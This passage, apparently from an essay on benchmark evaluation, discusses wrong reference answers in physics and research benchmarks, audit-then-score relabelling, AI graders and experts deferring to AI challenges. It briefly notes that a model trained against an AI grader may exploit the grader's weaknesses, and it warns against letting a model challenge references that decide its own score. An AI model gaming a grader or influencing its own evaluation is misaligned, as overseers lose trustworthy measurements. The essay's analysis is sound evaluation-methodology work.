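| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

Of the 250 apparent failures, the physicists blamed the model for only 12.

Some of these errors are beyond dispute. One PHYBench reference gives the tension in a rope as √6P/18. The model's answer, P/(3√6), is the same quantity but got no credit because the grader compared how the formulas were written. In an HLE question about the apparent angles between stars, the reference answer for (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄) is −√2. This ratio can't be negative, because a cosine is never more than 1. Anyone looking for a reason to reject the answer could have found this one well within five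 minutes. The author made an arithmetic slip in the last step, and the right answer is 2 − √2.

The rise in the HLE score warrants more caution. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions instead of repairing them, and the model had failed all 86 in the audit run. Before the audit, it averaged the equivalent of 95.5 correct answers to 202 questions. If none of those were among the 86, the removals alone would raise the score to 95.5/116, or 82%. So the removals can explain the entire increase, and the accuracy of the new score depends on the physicists' judgement about what to remove. If 12 of the 86 questions were sound and the model kept failing them, its score would be 71% instead of 79%. The PHYBench result is safer, because removing 13 questions could have raised that score only to about 30%. Nearly all of that improvement came from better grading.

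Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved the faulty questions despite the wrong reference, so they did not simply remove the questions it couldn't solve. This is a fair point about wrong references but a weaker one about ambiguous questions, which have no correct solution.

Two of the physicists reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56 of them (29%), which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of the 56, both agreed that the model was not at fault and disagreed only about whether the problem was the question or the grading. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't.

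The two reviewers agreed on whether the model was at fault for 89% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that they could agree on when it was wrong, because they rarely blamed it. Assuming that a verdict they shared was final, both blamed the model on at most 12 questions. So when at least one reviewer blamed the model, the other agreed at most 12 times out of 34.

Reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case. If it tended to excuse the model, both reviewers might have followed it.

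The other two tests had a better procedure. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, experts had to outline their own approach before they read the reference. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same automatic grader. Because the experts dropped only one question, they could not have produced this increase by discarding the model's failures. However, each question had only one reviewer.

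The model's score rose even more on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges. The official reference solutions are secret, so the physicists solved 56 of the challenges themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol had an official score of 32.3%, but against the physicists' solutions it scored 82.6% before they repaired any of the questions and 87.5% afterwards. Leaving out 14 challenges can't explain this, because even if the model had failed all 14, its official score on the other 56 would have been only about 40%. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in how the answers were graded. I think that's plausible, but the physicists were allowed to use AI tools while solving the challenges, and comparing the two sets of solutions would settle the matter.

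These audits can miss mistakes that a model and a reference share. On the first four tests, the physicists checked only answers that the original grader had rejected, so a question with a shared mistake stayed in and the model kept its point. Checking only rejected answers can therefore raise a model's score but hardly ever lower it. Organisers should also audit a random sample of the answers that matched the reference. If they check the references for 100 of these answers and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the other matching references are wrong.

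### Audit-then-score

Most audits happen once, usually after somebody complains. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) proposes making audits a permanent part of testing. Its method, *audit-then-score*, came out of a project at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University to check claims in long AI-written research reports.

The researchers first tested whether experts could produce reliable labels on their own. The experts had doctorates or were studying for one, and had published research in the areas they chose. Each picked the three reports they felt most confident about and judged whether the literature supported selected claims. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, such as a false citation or a conclusion that went too far. The experts knew about the hidden tests and had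 to pass them to be paid in full.

Experts working alone correctly judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims in the main test set. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. The experts apparently accepted many claims that looked reasonable. Expert labels won't necessarily be wrong 39% of the time in an ordinary collection, where false claims are less common. Huang and colleagues found that about 27% of the other claims lacked support.

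Audit-then-score starts with the experts' labels and works as follows:

1. An AI model, the *challenger*, judges every claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits a verdict with its evidence.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label and keeps whichever case is stronger.
4. The organisers publish a new version of the labels, and only then score the challenger.

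With experts as auditors and a stronger challenger in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and 90.9%. The later rounds also took less of the experts' time. The first labelling took about two thirds of it, and the third audit took less than 6%.

Some of the gain may come simply from experts rechecking their labels. The study had no group of experts who did this without AI help, and for Emery Cooper, who rated most of the LMCA arguments, rechecking accounted for most of the improvement. But the challengers also found evidence that the experts had missed, and rechecking alone would not always have uncovered it.

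Huang and colleagues tested two changes to the procedure. When they audited a random 75% of the disputes in each round instead of all of them, final accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.5%, so organisers with little money can leave some disputes for later. When they changed a label only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed, accuracy was slightly higher after the second round and slightly lower after the third.

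Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* presents the method as a new way to think about correct answers, though it is more accurate to call the labels a process. A label that has passed three audits is still a judgement, and the auditors can make the same mistake each time. The method works best when somebody can find a paper that settles the dispute. In philosophy, the challenger would submit an argument instead, and the auditor would have to decide whether it was good or merely persuasive.

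### When models do better than the reference

A reference collection limits how high a score can go. Suppose 82% of the references are right, as they would be if all 18% of the disputed HLE answers were wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time, its errors are independent of the references' errors, and the two never make the same mistake, it will score

0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78

A perfect model would score 82%. People who see a score of 78% will think the model fails on more than a fifth of the questions, when it fails on a twentieth.

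The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose a second model correctly answers 90% of the questions with right references and half of those with wrong ones, and repeats the reference's mistake on the other half. It is right on 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 82.8% of the questions. It also scores 82.8%, because it gains as many points by repeating the references' mistakes as it loses by answering correctly where the reference is wrong. It scores almost five points higher than the first model despite making more than three times as many errors.

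HealthBench asked some physicians to write answers without AI and others to improve answers that AI models had written. Physicians improved the average score of answers from September 2024 models, but not of answers from April 2025 models. An AI grader scored the results against physicians' criteria, so a physician who cut a long answer down to what the patient needed might have lost points. Still, if experts can't improve a model's answer, an answer they write alone is a doubtful standard for that model. Organisers can then switch to blind comparisons, as in GDPval, where a model's answer can beat the expert's.

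For conceptual questions, disagreement among the experts sets the ceiling. Cooper and colleagues combine three tests in their Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA, their dataset of rated arguments, counts for 60%. ACCoRD, their consistency test, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, count for 20% each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1 points.

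They estimate that a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain noise that no amount of good judgement can predict. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the ceiling of the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

An LMCA score is a correlation multiplied by 100. If the noise is random, a perfect judge's expected correlation is at most the square root of the ratings' reliability. A ceiling of 0.85 therefore implies a reliability of about 0.72.

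A model could score above 85 by learning the personal leanings of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments, without being a better judge. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start levelling off around August 2027. From then on, a higher score may reflect how well a model imitates one careful philosopher more than how well it reasons. More raters would raise the ceiling and make such imitation less useful.

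### How AI graders spread a wrong reference

Most organisers can't pay people to grade thousands of answers, so they have an AI grader compare each answer with the reference. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this grading depends on the reference, using questions that included a set on business and finance. When the AI graders had no correct reference, they agreed closely with human experts only on questions they could answer themselves. References written by experts largely solved this problem.

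This is a good argument for paying for expert references, but it also shows why wrong ones do so much damage. An AI grader relies on the reference most when it can't answer the question itself, which is also when it can't tell that the reference is wrong. Even a grader that could tell may be instructed not to check. HLE instructs its AI grader to consider only whether the two answers match, and not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the grading consistent, but when the reference is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses a point.

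The mistake can then spread to other projects. For example, Nie and colleagues used HLE's answers to measure how well their automatic checks work on unsolved questions. If HLE's reference was wrong and a check rejected a correct answer, they would have counted that rejection as a success. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers who train models to score higher on faulty tests risk penalising correct reasoning.

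Expert ratings can improve an AI grader even if it doesn't see them when it grades. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the researchers trained a fairly small model on a few hundred LMCA ratings. The model had previously given very high scores to many critiques that experts considered very weak, but after training it gave none of them 0.9 or more. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model had not simply memorised phrases.

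The results are encouraging because so few ratings were enough. But a model that learns an expert's judgement this quickly will also learn the expert's mistakes, which are harder to find in a trained model than in a list of references. The researchers also expect that a model trained to get high scores from such a grader would find ways to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

A simple precaution is to have the AI grader first grade the answer strictly against the reference and then, without changing the grade, note whether the reference may be wrong and why. If it flags the same problem with the reference while grading answers from several different models, a person should check the reference.

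### AI help and the risk of deferring to it

The hidden claims in Huang and colleagues' study show how often experts followed the AI in the first audit.

| Expert's first label | AI's verdict | Claims | Final label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts changed their minds 80% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, but only 17% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right, so they didn't simply defer to it. They ended up with 115 right labels, compared with 87 on their own and 104 for the AI alone. The 17% is based on only the 23 claims in the third row, though, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

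When the expert and the AI were both wrong, the final label was always wrong. An audit that relies on disputes can't catch these errors, because an expert and an AI that make the same mistake don't disagree.

Whether an audit with a 17% error of this kind improves a collection of references depends on how many were wrong to begin with. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 references and challenges 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, and that auditors accept 80% of the valid challenges and 17% of the invalid ones.

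| | Wrong references at the start | Corrected | Newly spoiled | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor collection | 180 | 115 | 14 | 79 |
| Good collection | 20 | 13 | 17 | 24 |

The audit removes more than half of the errors from the poor collection but leaves the good one slightly worse. A good collection has many more right references for the AI to challenge, which gives it more chances to mislead an auditor. AI help is clearly worth having for a collection like HLE, but organisers should demand stronger evidence before changing references that several careful experts have already checked.

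Experts may also be more likely to defer to an AI when they know less about the topic. Hwang and colleagues found that people close to a topic, but not specialists in it, switched to an AI's answer more readily than specialists did. In a new field, most of the available auditors will be non-specialists of this kind. As models improve, their remaining mistakes will probably become harder to recognise.

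So auditors, like graders, should write down their own verdict before they see the AI's. The AI should point them to a passage, calculation or counterexample that they can check themselves, because a confident summary gives them nothing to check. Organisers can measure how often auditors defer to the AI by including a few false challenges to references that the organisers have good reason to trust. An auditor who accepts five out of twenty false challenges should get help or be moved to other work. It is also better not to let a model challenge the references that will decide its own score, unless a human or an unrelated model decides whether the challenge is right.

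Huang and colleagues eventually want AI auditors to handle most updates. In their tests, an AI auditor that compared two models' verdicts did better on the hidden claims than either model alone. They would start an audit only when a new challenger beats the current labels on the hidden claims, and bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. They chose this limit because repeated updates could gradually fit the labels to the tendencies of the models involved. Both rules depend on having hidden claims with known answers. Organisers with purely conceptual questions don't have such claims, so they should keep people in charge of every change.

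### What to record for each reference

An auditor can't do much with a reference that comes with only a final score, because the score doesn't show who checked what. Take the invented answer from earlier that recommends using an AI system to decide which patients a hospital's doctors see first. After the graders had discussed it and somebody had challenged it, its record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
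|---|---|
| Question | Version 2, which adds that a doctor is always on duty |
| Why there is no ground truth | The error rates are testable, but whether patients should wait because of a machine is a question of values |
| How the question was selected | Chosen by hospital staff, with no filter for what models get wrong |
| Scores | Grace 0.8, Hugo 0.4, Ines 0.3 at first; 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 after regrading |
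| Remaining objection | Ines thinks that no patient should have to wait because of a machine's decision |
| What someone verified | Hugo read the studies on error rates; nobody checked the cost estimate |
| AI help | None before the first scores; later, one model searched for contrary studies |
| Challenges | A user cited a newer trial with a higher error rate; two auditors accepted this and corrected the answer |
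| Effect on scores | Organisers regraded all models against the corrected answer and kept the old results under the old version |
| Next check | When another trial appears, or when models from two developers give the same contrary answer |

Organisers should keep rejected challenges as well, with the reasons, so that the next auditor doesn't have to start again. They should also attach the version number of the references to every score they publish. Otherwise a model may seem to have improved when only the references have changed.

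The entry about what someone verified is probably the most useful and the easiest to fill in dishonestly. For many HLE questions at release, it should have read "the answer looks possible, but no reviewer has worked through the solution."
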